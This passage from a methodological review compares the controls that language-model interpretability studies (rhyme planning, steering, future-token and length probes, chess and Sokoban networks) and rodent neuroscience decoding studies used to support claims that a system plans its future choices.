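*What's the plan?* describes the best-known evidence for both conditions, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line also dropped "like a starving", which had set up "rabbit". Injecting a feature for "green" could make the model end on that word, although it does not rhyme.

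These examples are striking but few, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the model is closed. Maar and colleagues therefore looked for the same effects in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered between 20 pairs of rhyme families, using 85 training lines per family and changing the state at only one token. In most models, the target rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

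Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but as with patching, an improvising model would respond to that too. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone cannot explain this pattern, since Ma and Rui found no such effect in a Llama-3 model nearly eight times as large as Gemma2 9B.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model no longer has "brick" to rhyme with. If it still writes "trick" more often than chance would predict, the earlier words in the line already lead toward that word. All the models scored above chance. The models recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as they recovered the original rhyme from normal lines.

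Topic may explain some of this. A first line that ends in "light" is likely to be about light or darkness, and a second line on the same subject may end in "night" even if the network didn't plan the rhyme. Steering keeps the first line the same, but a vector averaged over lines that end in "-ight" may also encode the subjects those lines usually have. Word pairs matched for meaning, like Ma and Rui's "dark" and "night", would make the test stricter.

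Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line of a couplet, they suppressed the features for one rhyme sound and amplified those for another. The largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, while they normally rhyme in about 60%. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. To check that this was more than ordinary variation, Hanna and Ameisen compared these changes with the differences between random samples from the same model. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steering changed the line earlier than sampling did.

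But the new words did not suit the new rhyme any better. Under steering, a model was equally likely to finish with the new rhyme whether the preceding words came from the steered line or the original. Without steering, the model still completed the words from the steered line with the old rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. To establish backward planning, a test therefore has to show that the intervening words make the intended ending easier to reach, not just that they change.

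| | Lindsey and colleagues | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23 open models | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters |
| Change | Suppress or inject features for a word | Add the average difference between two rhyme families | Suppress one rhyme sound and amplify another |
| Position | Line break | Last word or line break, whichever worked better | End of the first line |
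| New rhyme | Yes, in the examples shown | About as often as normal rhymes in most models | About 40% in the largest models |
| Earlier words | Changed to suit the new ending | Made the new rhyme likelier than chance | Changed, but did not make the new rhyme likelier |

Qwen3 models appear in both of the larger studies, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. The tests also require different amounts of preparation. Maar and colleagues' test compares the rate with chance, and a model could pass it with one or two well-placed words at the end of a line. Hanna and Ameisen found features for particular words, such as "night", that became active just before the model wrote "in the night". But when they used such features to steer Qwen3-14B in ordinary stories, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had adapted to it. Both results would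 make sense if these models start preparing for a rhyme only in the last few words of the line.

Maar and colleagues show how such preparation can work in Gemma2 9B. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally favours "every trick", but when steered towards an "-ain" rhyme it favours "sun and rain". In four couplets, two attention heads that read from the last word and the line break accounted for 59% to 93% of the shift at positions like this one. The researchers chose positions where steering had a large effect, so these figures do not describe a typical word.

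Nainani and colleagues tested the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign that the model had planned the rhyme. Features for "habit" influenced the output only at the final word, and suppressing them did not change the earlier words.

In their study, a feature counts as planning only if it promotes a later word and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later word, and removes the later word. These effects of suppression are not fully independent, because changing the next token often changes the rest of the text, which may remove the later word. In one programming task, suppressing a feature for "2" made the model start a recursive function instead of a formula. The "2" disappeared, but any other disturbance that led to the recursive function might also have removed it. A test that inserts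 a different later word and checks whether the model produces it, as with "green", is harder to pass by accident.

### What an intervention can create or miss

A successful swap shows that the network can respond to the inserted state, but not that it normally relies on that position. In the couplet, the swap makes the line break indicate "night" while the last word still indicates "storm", a conflict that never arises in an ordinary run. Ma and Rui concede that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when a researcher inserts it.

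Their own results offer some evidence against that. In Gemma-3-27B, swapping in the donor's state at the last word changed the rhyme well in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30, just as the effect of swapping at the line break rose, as one would expect if the model had already moved the rhyme information to the line break.

However, Maar and colleagues found that blocking attention to the line break in Gemma-3-27B left its rhyming largely intact. The model can apparently use the line break but doesn't need it, because it can fall back on the last word. Swapping a state tests whether it is enough to change the output, while blocking it tests whether the output depends on it. Researchers who run only one of these tests can easily mistake a backup route for the main one, or the reverse.

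An intervention can also be so strong that the model writes nonsense. This happened in some of Nainani and colleagues' tests, including one where the model wrote a stream of "the". They labelled such cases "can't say", even when the output met their criteria for planning. Hanna and Ameisen chose their intervention strengths by trial and error, multiplying the new rhyme's features by seven and the old ones by −3. Reporting results across a range of strengths would show whether an effect appears before the text starts to break down.

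An intervention can also work through a mechanism the researcher did not intend. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and steered the model towards the answer 1 at the question mark. On this question the model then wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Steering might have changed only the verb, and the model might then have written "1" because it agrees with "is". To check, they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". Steering must therefore have affected the number other than through the verb.

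That control is simple and could be used much more widely, but the effect it tests was rare. Across the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced the new verb in only 9.4% of cases and the new number in 9.0%. If the question about keys was one of the ten in the test set, it accounts for almost all of the effect on the verb.

A swap can fail to change the output even when the swapped state contributes to it. Suppose later tokens take 30% of their information about the rhyme from the line break and 70% from the last word. If "warm" counts as 1 and "night" as −1, a swap at the line break gives 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, which is still positive, so the model writes "warm". The near-zero success rates in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models therefore rule out a dominant role for the line break but not a minor one. They also do not rule out a plan at the last word, where every successful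 swap has two explanations.

Replacing both states does not help, because it also replaces the model's record of the word to be rhymed. A more informative donor line would end in the same word as the original. If one line ending in "storm" leads the model to "warm" and another leads it to "form", both states contain the same word and sound. A swap that turned "warm" into "form" would then have to carry something else, either the choice of rhyme or the topic that led to it. Matching the two lines for topic as closely as possible would help to distinguish these possibilities.

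## Which controls published claims of planning ran

Seven recent papers that decode a coming choice, route or stretch of text give some idea of which controls researchers run. Five use recordings from rats or mice, and two probe language models. The papers were hand-picked to cover a range of controls, from a bare comparison with 50% to session permutation, so this is not a survey of either field. "Not reported" means that a paper's account of its decoding result does not mention the control, though the researchers may still have run it. Four better-known studies are included for comparison but are not in the table of controls.

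### What counted as chance

The best-known claim that replay represents future paths comes from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. Rats searched for reward in an open arena, 2 metres square, with 36 wells in the floor. The reward alternated between a home well, which changed each day, and an unpredictable well. Before a rat set off for home, the sequences decoded from its place cells tended to run from its current position towards the home well. They matched the path the rat was about to take better than the path it had just taken, even when that combination of start and goal was new.

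A decoder of this kind learns only where each cell fires while the rat runs. Its training data do not include which path follows which burst of spikes, so it cannot have memorised those pairings. The claim still needs a fair chance level, and the path the rat has just taken is a sensible comparison.

Tong, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, used the same kind of decoder but a simpler chance level. Rats in a T-maze learned over five days that one arm gave sugar water for 4 seconds and the other for 2. The researchers then lengthened the 2-second reward to 8 seconds. The rats lost their old preference within a day or two and then reversed it. Between trials the rats drank at the start of the maze, and the researchers checked whether replay while they drank favoured the arm the rat chose next.

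| Day | Replay matched the next choice | Replay matched the previous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Old preference established | 50.6% of 81 trials | 54.3% of 81 |
| Day before the new preference appeared | 65.7% of 70 | 45.1% of 71 |
| First day of the new preference | 53.1% of 64 | 50.0% of 62 |
| Rewards changed, but preference did not follow (four rats) | 44.1% of 34 | 60.0% of 35 |

Each score was tested against 50% with a one-sided binomial test, and only the score of 65.7% was significant (p = 0.0057). Correcting for all eight tests would raise that p-value to 0.046, which is still just significant.

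It is less clear whether 50% is the right comparison. Suppose a rat goes left on 60% of trials, and its replays favour the left arm 80% of the time for a reason unrelated to its choices. Replay and choice will still agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of trials. The rats had no strong preference that day, by definition, and their choices were steady over the session, so any such bias should be small. Shuffling the choices within each rat's session would have measured this bias.

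Tong and colleagues conclude that replay predicts the next choice only while memory is being updated. That conclusion requires the 65.7% to differ from the other scores, not just from 50%. Even if one treats every trial as independent, comparing it directly with the 50.6% gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, and with the 53.1% about 0.14. The result is worth following up, but the evidence for a difference between days is weaker than it appears from the list of significant and non-significant scores.

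(Detection was also lenient. An event counted as replay if it passed at the 0.05 level for any of four stretches of the maze. If the four tests were independent, 18.5% of events without replay would pass. That is less worrying here than in a claim that replay exists, because false events should dilute a link with the next choice and not create one.)

The other four animal studies trained a decoder on the choices themselves, which makes slow drift a bigger danger. They handled it in three ways.

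*Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* shuffled the left and right choice labels among trials. It used a circular shift for its other main result, that prefrontal activity tracks how far a trial has progressed, but not for choice. The omission probably matters little here, although it would be a serious gap in many experiments. The computer picked one of two striped patterns pseudorandomly on each trial and the trained mice mostly followed it, so their choices had little autocorrelation and drift should do little harm.

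In *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) studied five mice that freely chose which arm of a Y-maze to search for water. Before each run, the mouse waited three seconds for the door of a small start station to open. It then ran up the stem and into one arm. The water was at the end of a random arm on each trial. A decoder used hippocampal activity from the three-second wait to predict which arm the mouse would choose, and it beat chance from the third day.

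The researchers built the null distribution by permuting the labels in blocks, which keeps runs of similar choices together but does not preserve trends longer than a block. The paper does not give the block length. Longer trends are plausible because when a mouse came to favour one arm, the researchers changed the amount or frequency of water there until the visits evened out. A session could therefore contain a mostly-left stretch followed by a mostly-right one.

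The size of the reported effect is also hard to judge. The paper reports p < 0.0001 from a Mann–Whitney test, but with one real score and one shuffled score for each of five mice, that test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.008. The test must therefore have used more data points, such as scores from repeated shuffles. A simpler count of right and wrong predictions over all mice was not significant for the first four days together (p = 0.09) but was for days 18 to 21 (p < 0.001), so the later result is safer.

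Session permutation controls for the longer trends. Richman and colleagues predicted whether a hungry and thirsty mouse would choose food or water, and tested their population decoder against both circular and session permutation. They had seven sessions from seven mice, which allows 5,040 pairings. They also found that about 20% of single neurons carried information about the coming choice, but they tested this only with circular permutation, which is less reliable.

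*Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses session permutation more fully than any other paper in the sample. Head-fixed mice turned a wheel left or right after a tone. One direction was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after blocks of 125 to 175 trials. Blocks that long can easily produce nonsense correlations.

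The researchers recorded 19,893 units (probably single neurons, based on spike sorting) in 42 sessions from 10 mice. They decoded the choice from the 200 milliseconds before the tone, while the mouse had to hold the wheel still, and summed the log likelihood across sessions. Of the six areas they analysed in detail, only the front part of the secondary motor cortex gave better decoding than the permuted sessions (p < 0.00001; p > 0.01 for every other area). It still gave better decoding than the other areas when the researchers used the same number of neurons from each. Once the wheel was turning, all six areas reflected the choice.

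### The last choice and the body

Session permutation does not separate a signal of the coming choice from a memory of earlier ones. An animal can follow a habit that the task does not reward. Lebedeva and colleagues' mice kept choosing the old side for about 11 trials after a swap, when an ideal player would have needed about two, and collected rewards on 62% of trials instead of 77%. Altamira-Camacho and colleagues argue that memory was not an issue in their maze, because the water was placed at random and a mouse had no need to recall the previous trial, but random placement does not rule out such a habit.

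In the Y-maze, the three-second wait began as soon as the mouse returned from the previous arm. The hippocampus had distinct maps for returning from the left and from the right, and some of that activity could linger into the wait. If the mice tended to alternate, or to go back to an arm where they had just been rewarded, a decoder could use the lingering activity to predict the next arm. Altamira-Camacho and colleagues do not report how well the previous choice predicts the next, but they could check this with the sequence of choices they already have.

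Lebedeva and colleagues went much further into this question, and the answer changed what their result means. They fitted the choices with a model in which the log odds of turning right are P + R + b. R is a running average of which side has been paying off, and b is a fixed bias. P is a running average of past choices, whether rewarded or not:

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + α(λCₜ − Pₜ)

Cₜ is 1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn, α sets how quickly old choices fade, and λ sets how large P can become. P influenced the mice more than three times as much as R did.

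Activity before the tone could have reflected a decision already made, or it could have reflected P, which is correlated with the coming choice but doesn't determine it. To separate these possibilities, the researchers compared trials that ended in the same turn. Activity still varied with P (p = 0.0001) but not detectably with R (p = 0.1). One neuron fired almost no spikes after a long run of right turns, but was active after a run of left turns even when the mouse was about to turn right.

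An area whose activity predicts the next choice turned out to be tracking the previous choices. The reverse test, whether the activity predicts the choice once P is known, is not reported. That is the test that would measure any gain over a present-and-past baseline.

Richman and colleagues compared the decoder's predictions after trials in which an odour told the mouse that a reward was available and after trials in which a different odour told it that none was. The decoder did about equally well after both (p = 0.33), so it was not just reading the taste of the last reward. It could still have been reading the mouse's last choice. They found that the last choice predicts the next one better than the animal's hunger and thirst do, but their main text gives no score for predictions from neurons and last choice combined.

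An animal's current posture can also predict its choice. In the prefrontal study, mice walked freely in front of a touchscreen and had to approach the left or right panel. The video was too dark to track the whole body, so the researchers tracked a light on the miniature microscope attached to each mouse's head. The light's position and speed alone predicted the choice in all three mice. When the researchers removed what these measures could explain from the neural activity, decoding was no longer significant in any mouse, either in the second before the choice or around the choice itself. At stimulus onset, decoding had been significant in only one mouse, and that effect also disappeared.

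The paper therefore describes the signal as "choice-related" and does not claim that it is independent of movement. The regression may have removed part of a real signal, as any correction for posture can. With three mice, a weak remaining signal would also be easy to miss. But without this analysis, the rise in accuracy before the choice would have looked like a sign of a decision forming.

The mice in the other two electrode studies had their heads fixed, which reduces movement but does not eliminate it. A mouse that holds a wheel still can move its face and shift its weight, and small movements partly revealed the choices of Richman and colleagues' mice.

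### Silencing the area that predicts

Among the five animal studies, only Lebedeva and colleagues report interfering with the area their decoder read. They used mice in which blue light activates inhibitory neurons, which silence the cells around them. On a random 20% of trials, the light came on at the tone and stayed on until the mouse chose, for up to 4.8 seconds. The mice then repeated their previous choice less often and took longer to respond (a median of 2.58 seconds against 1.91).

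The same experiment included two controls. In one, the light came on after the outcome instead of before the choice, and this did not detectably change how often the mice repeated a choice. In the other, six different mice received the light 1 mm deeper, in the medial prefrontal cortex. Silencing that area during the choice had no significant effect, and the effects in the two areas differed significantly (p = 0.01). General disturbance, the sound of the laser shutter and light leaking downwards are therefore poor explanations for the original effect.

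What they silenced does not exactly match what they decoded. The decoder used activity from the 200 milliseconds before the tone, and the light came on only after that window. Silencing also removed everything the area was doing, including any part it plays in turning the wheel. The pattern still fits well with their reading that the area carries a tendency to repeat, since the mice repeat less without it. The decoded future largely reflected the past, and although it probably contributed to the choice, it would be odd to call it planning.

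Richman and colleagues also intervened, but on an input, by stimulating thirst-signaling neurons in 10-second periods. Hungry mice often switched from food to water and kept choosing water for at least 10 seconds after the stimulation stopped, which suggests a lasting internal state. This does not show that the state is the widespread activity they decoded.

### Decoders of text that has not been written

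Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) started much of the work on language models with *Future Lens*. They tried to recover the tokens at least two positions ahead from a single hidden state in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Their best method inserted the state into a new context behind a learned prompt, and it reproduced the model's own later predictions with more than 48% accuracy at some layers. They compared it with a bigram baseline, which uses only the current token. A hidden state also contains information about earlier tokens, so beating that baseline is a modest requirement. A learned prompt can learn a lot by itself too, as Li and colleagues found when theirs learned random tags.

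Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, aimed at whole paragraphs. They worked with Llama-3.2-3B, which wrote about a million texts, and read its activations at the blank line between one paragraph and the next. They tried two decoders:

- The first involves no training. It places the activations from the blank line into a copy of the model that has no other text to go on, and lets the copy write.
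- The second is a linear map, trained on 100,000 examples. It turns activations from the last 12 layers into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate system can expand into a paragraph.

They scored each decoded paragraph by its similarity to the real one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the paragraph | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 |
| Untrained decoder | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
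| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Model rewriting the paragraph with the full text available | 0.82 |

The comparison with five revealed tokens helps put the score on a scale. But neither it nor the blank context measures what a reader of the earlier text could have guessed. Every text began with a request that named its title and topics. If the article is about migraine, a decoder that detects only "migraine" will produce text far more similar to the next paragraph than a model with no context will.

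In one of the paper's examples, the original paragraph was about a poetry conference in Toronto in 2015, and the linear map produced one about a conference in Cologne in 2019. Over the whole test, the map's output was at least in a related field 76% of the time, but shared details with some supporting facts only 3% of the time. The figures for the untrained decoder were 43% and 15%. A suitable baseline would be a second linear map that receives a vector for the previous paragraph or the request, but not the activations. Pochinkov and colleagues do not report one.

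They do have some protection against the decoder's own learning. The untrained method cannot memorise, and it clearly beat the blank context. A nonlinear map also did no better than the linear one, which is mildly reassuring because a decoder that benefits from memorising would usually benefit from more capacity. They report neither a control task nor an untrained network.

A more obvious gap is that the paper does not say whether it kept all paragraphs from the same text together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The million texts yielded about ten paragraphs each, and paragraphs from one text share a subject and often phrases. If some went into training and others into the test, the map could have learned the subject of a test text directly.

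A further experiment used a different model, Gemma-2-9B, which wrote a first paragraph on one topic and a second on another. The researchers applied the untrained decoder at each token near the boundary. Over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. They call the model relatively myopic. At the blank line, the model must also produce the first word on the new topic, so features that help with the next token could account for the jump there.

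The untrained decoder is itself a kind of intervention, since the transplanted activations change what the copy writes. But the copy has no competing text in its context. In an ordinary run, the model can still attend to the request and may take the topic from there. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open to what extent the decoded information causes the output.

### Reading the length off the request

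The baseline problem is most serious in *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to keep to a requested length. The method rewards models for hitting the target and also trains them to count the words in what they have just written. It raised scores on tests of length by about 20 points, averaged over four models.

Zhang and colleagues base their claim about planning on a short analysis near the end of the paper. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 prompts asking for between 128 and 512 words, then trained a linear probe to predict the length of each answer from the hidden state at the first generated token. The correlation between predicted and actual length was negligible in early layers and rose sharply around layer 10. It was highest in the model trained with LARFT, which they interpret as a better ability to plan.

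Each prompt stated the target. A probe that found only the requested number would predict the actual length quite well, and would do so best in the model that obeys best. One can estimate by how much. On a broader test of length, the average answer missed its target by 31% in the original model, 17% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 11% after LARFT. Suppose the targets are spread evenly from 128 to 512 words, and the misses are normally distributed, unrelated to the target and of this average size at its midpoint. The correlation between the requested and the actual length is then

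r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the targets, about 111 words, and e is that of the misses.

| Model | Average miss | e (words) | Correlation from the request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 124 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17% | 69 | 0.85 |
| LARFT | 11% | 43 | 0.93 |

These figures are rough, but LARFT scores highest, as it does in the paper, without any of the models planning anything. The rise at layer 10 could be the point at which attention has brought the requested number to the last position. The fair test is whether the hidden state predicts if an answer will be longer or shorter than requested. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test, a control task, or any intervention on the state the probe reads.

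They repeated the probe at the last generated token and could decode length from the second layer. They call this awareness of length. Models of this kind encode each token's position in the text, so a probe might read the length from the position.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether models use the signal at the first token. They trained models only to count words, without rewarding them for following length requests. Scores on following those requests barely changed, from 46.0 to 46.8 in one model and from 40.9 to 40.7 in another. After later reinforcement learning, the models that had practised counting had gained about 4 points more than those that had not. Counting practice apparently helps a model learn to control length, but the experiment provides little evidence about the first-token signal.

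### Networks that play games

Two studies of game-playing networks ran a wider set of controls than either text study. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner and colleagues (2024), trained probes to predict the best move two turns ahead in puzzles that a strong chess network solves, with 92% accuracy. The researchers also trained the same probes on a randomly initialised network given the same positions. This comparison partly serves as both a present baseline and a control for the probe's capacity, because a probe on the random network should still benefit from anything it can work out from a scrambled encoding of the position.

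They then replaced activations on single squares with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where a later move would end harmed the network's choice of first move unusually strongly. Together with the earlier result from disabling attention heads, this is much stronger evidence of look-ahead than the 92% alone. The puzzles were chosen because a weaker network gets them wrong, so the result applies to positions where looking ahead matters and is weaker evidence about ordinary play.

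In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The baseline probe took the board as input instead of the network's activations, which is the input-only control that both text studies lack.

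The researchers also added the probes' weight vectors to the activations at chosen squares, which could make the network follow a different route. This tests the content of the plan, much as swapping "night" for "warm" does in a couplet. When the network had extra steps of computation before its first move, the decoded plans improved and it solved more levels. If the probes were reading only a correlate of the board, there would be no obvious reason for the decoded plans to improve with extra computation.

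These controls are easier to run in games. The board is a complete record of the present, so there is no unmeasured posture to control for, and a wrong plan leads to a visibly different route. In prose, many continuations are equally acceptable, so it is harder to tell which one the model planned.

### The controls side by side

All seven papers in the sample either tested their trained decoders on held-out data or used a decoder that was never trained on the future state. The table leaves this out.

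| Study | Allows for drift or related samples | Present-and-past baseline | Check on the decoder's own learning | Comparison system | Intervention on what was decoded | Control on the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Not reported; compared with 50% | Previous choice tested separately | Not needed; decoder learned places | Day without a change of preference | Not reported | – |
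| *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles* | Not reported for choice; trial labels shuffled | Head position and speed | Not reported | Somatosensory cortex of other mice | Not reported | – |
| Altamira-Camacho and colleagues | In part; labels permuted in blocks | Not reported | Not reported | First two days in the maze | Not reported | – |
| Richman and colleagues | Session permutation | Movement and last reward, tested separately | Not reported | Many brain regions | Thirst neurons only | – |
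| Lebedeva and colleagues | Session permutation | Past choices, after removing the coming one | Repeated with a penalty on the weights | Five other areas | Area silenced | Other area, other time |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Not reported | Blank context; earlier text not reported | Second decoder without training | Untrained network not reported | Transplant into a blank context | Not reported |
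| Zhang and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Penalty on the weights | Same model, trained differently | Not reported | – |

As one might expect, the brain studies reviewed here tended to neglect what the decoder learns for itself, and the network studies tended to neglect dependence between samples, though both patterns need some qualification.

No animal study in the table reports a control task with random labels. But most of them used only two arms or two cues, which is too few for such a task, and the decoder in Tong and colleagues' study was not trained on choices. Lebedeva and colleagues did repeat their analysis of P with a method that forces most weights to zero, and found the same area. The missing control is therefore a less serious fault in these papers than the empty cells suggest.

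Neither text study reports a split or a null distribution designed for related samples. The resulting risk differs because Pochinkov and colleagues had about ten paragraphs from each text, whereas Zhang and colleagues had one answer to each of 100 prompts. Those answers could be close to independent, unless the same instruction appeared with several target lengths.

No paper in either field reports a full present-and-past baseline. Five of the seven report part of one, but none reports how much its decoder adds to everything an observer could have known. The information needed was easy to obtain, since the last choice is in every behavioural record and the target length is in every prompt. Researchers probably omit the baseline because they compare decoders with chance by habit, which tests only whether a decoder's accuracy could be luck. Zhang and colleagues' probe was also a small addition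 to a paper about training, and the main result did not depend on it.

Other gaps have practical causes. The prefrontal study had three mice with one recording each, too few for session permutation to reach significance. But Altamira-Camacho and colleagues recorded five mice on each day, and Tong and colleagues had six rats. Both had enough sessions for the test, although Tong and colleagues had only about 12 usable trials per rat and day. Lebedeva and colleagues probably benefited from having Harris as a co-author, since his work on nonsense correlations describes the test.

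Tracking the body takes equipment that some laboratories lack. The touchscreen experiment took place in dim light, so its researchers could track only a single point on the head. Silencing a brain area takes far more work. Lebedeva and colleagues needed 12 more mice with implants and over 90,000 trials to do it once, with its control. Editing a network's hidden state takes minutes, so network studies have less reason to omit it. The difficulty is choosing what to insert, because a paragraph has no clear alternative in the way that a rhyme or a route does.

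A brain also has no version with random weights, so the animal studies used substitutes, which test different things. In Altamira-Camacho and colleagues' study, activity on the first two days did not predict the arm, although the mice, maze and decoder were the same as on later days. This is evidence against a fault in the method, but the mice also became faster and more direct with practice, so their behaviour before a run may have become more predictable.

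The somatosensory cortex in the touchscreen study is a weaker comparison. The recordings came from two other mice, and decoding stayed at chance even around the choice, when the animals were moving left or right. One might expect an area that handles touch to reflect the direction of movement, so the recordings may have been too poor, or in the wrong part of the area, to show it.

### When someone ran the missing control

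The touchscreen study included the control in the same paper, and the control removed the evidence for a choice signal separate from movement. In other cases, a different group ran the control later.

Pfeiffer and Foster's home well was both the rat's next goal and a place where it had already found rewards. When Gillespie and colleagues separated the two, replay was not linked to the rat's next choice. This does not overturn the earlier result, because the tasks differ. In the open arena, a rat had to find a new path to a known place, while in Gillespie's maze it only had to pick an arm. But the claim that replay before a run depicts the coming path no longer holds in general. Tong and colleagues' mixed scores also fit this conclusion better than the idea that replay simply forecasts the path.

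Claims about action-value neurons in the striatum had a similar history. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reviewed the published claims and concluded that every one was vulnerable to drift, a second confound, or both. In the recordings they retested, most of the apparent action-value neurons no longer qualified. Shin and colleagues still found more of these neurons than expected by chance in their own recordings.

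In language model research, the control that was added late was usually an intervention. Hanna and Ameisen replicated Dong and colleagues' probe results for the animal in a story, but swapping the states that the probes read rarely made the model produce the other animal. Ma and Rui ran probes and swaps together from the start. Of the three largest models with a clear probe signal at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B passed the swap test at that position.
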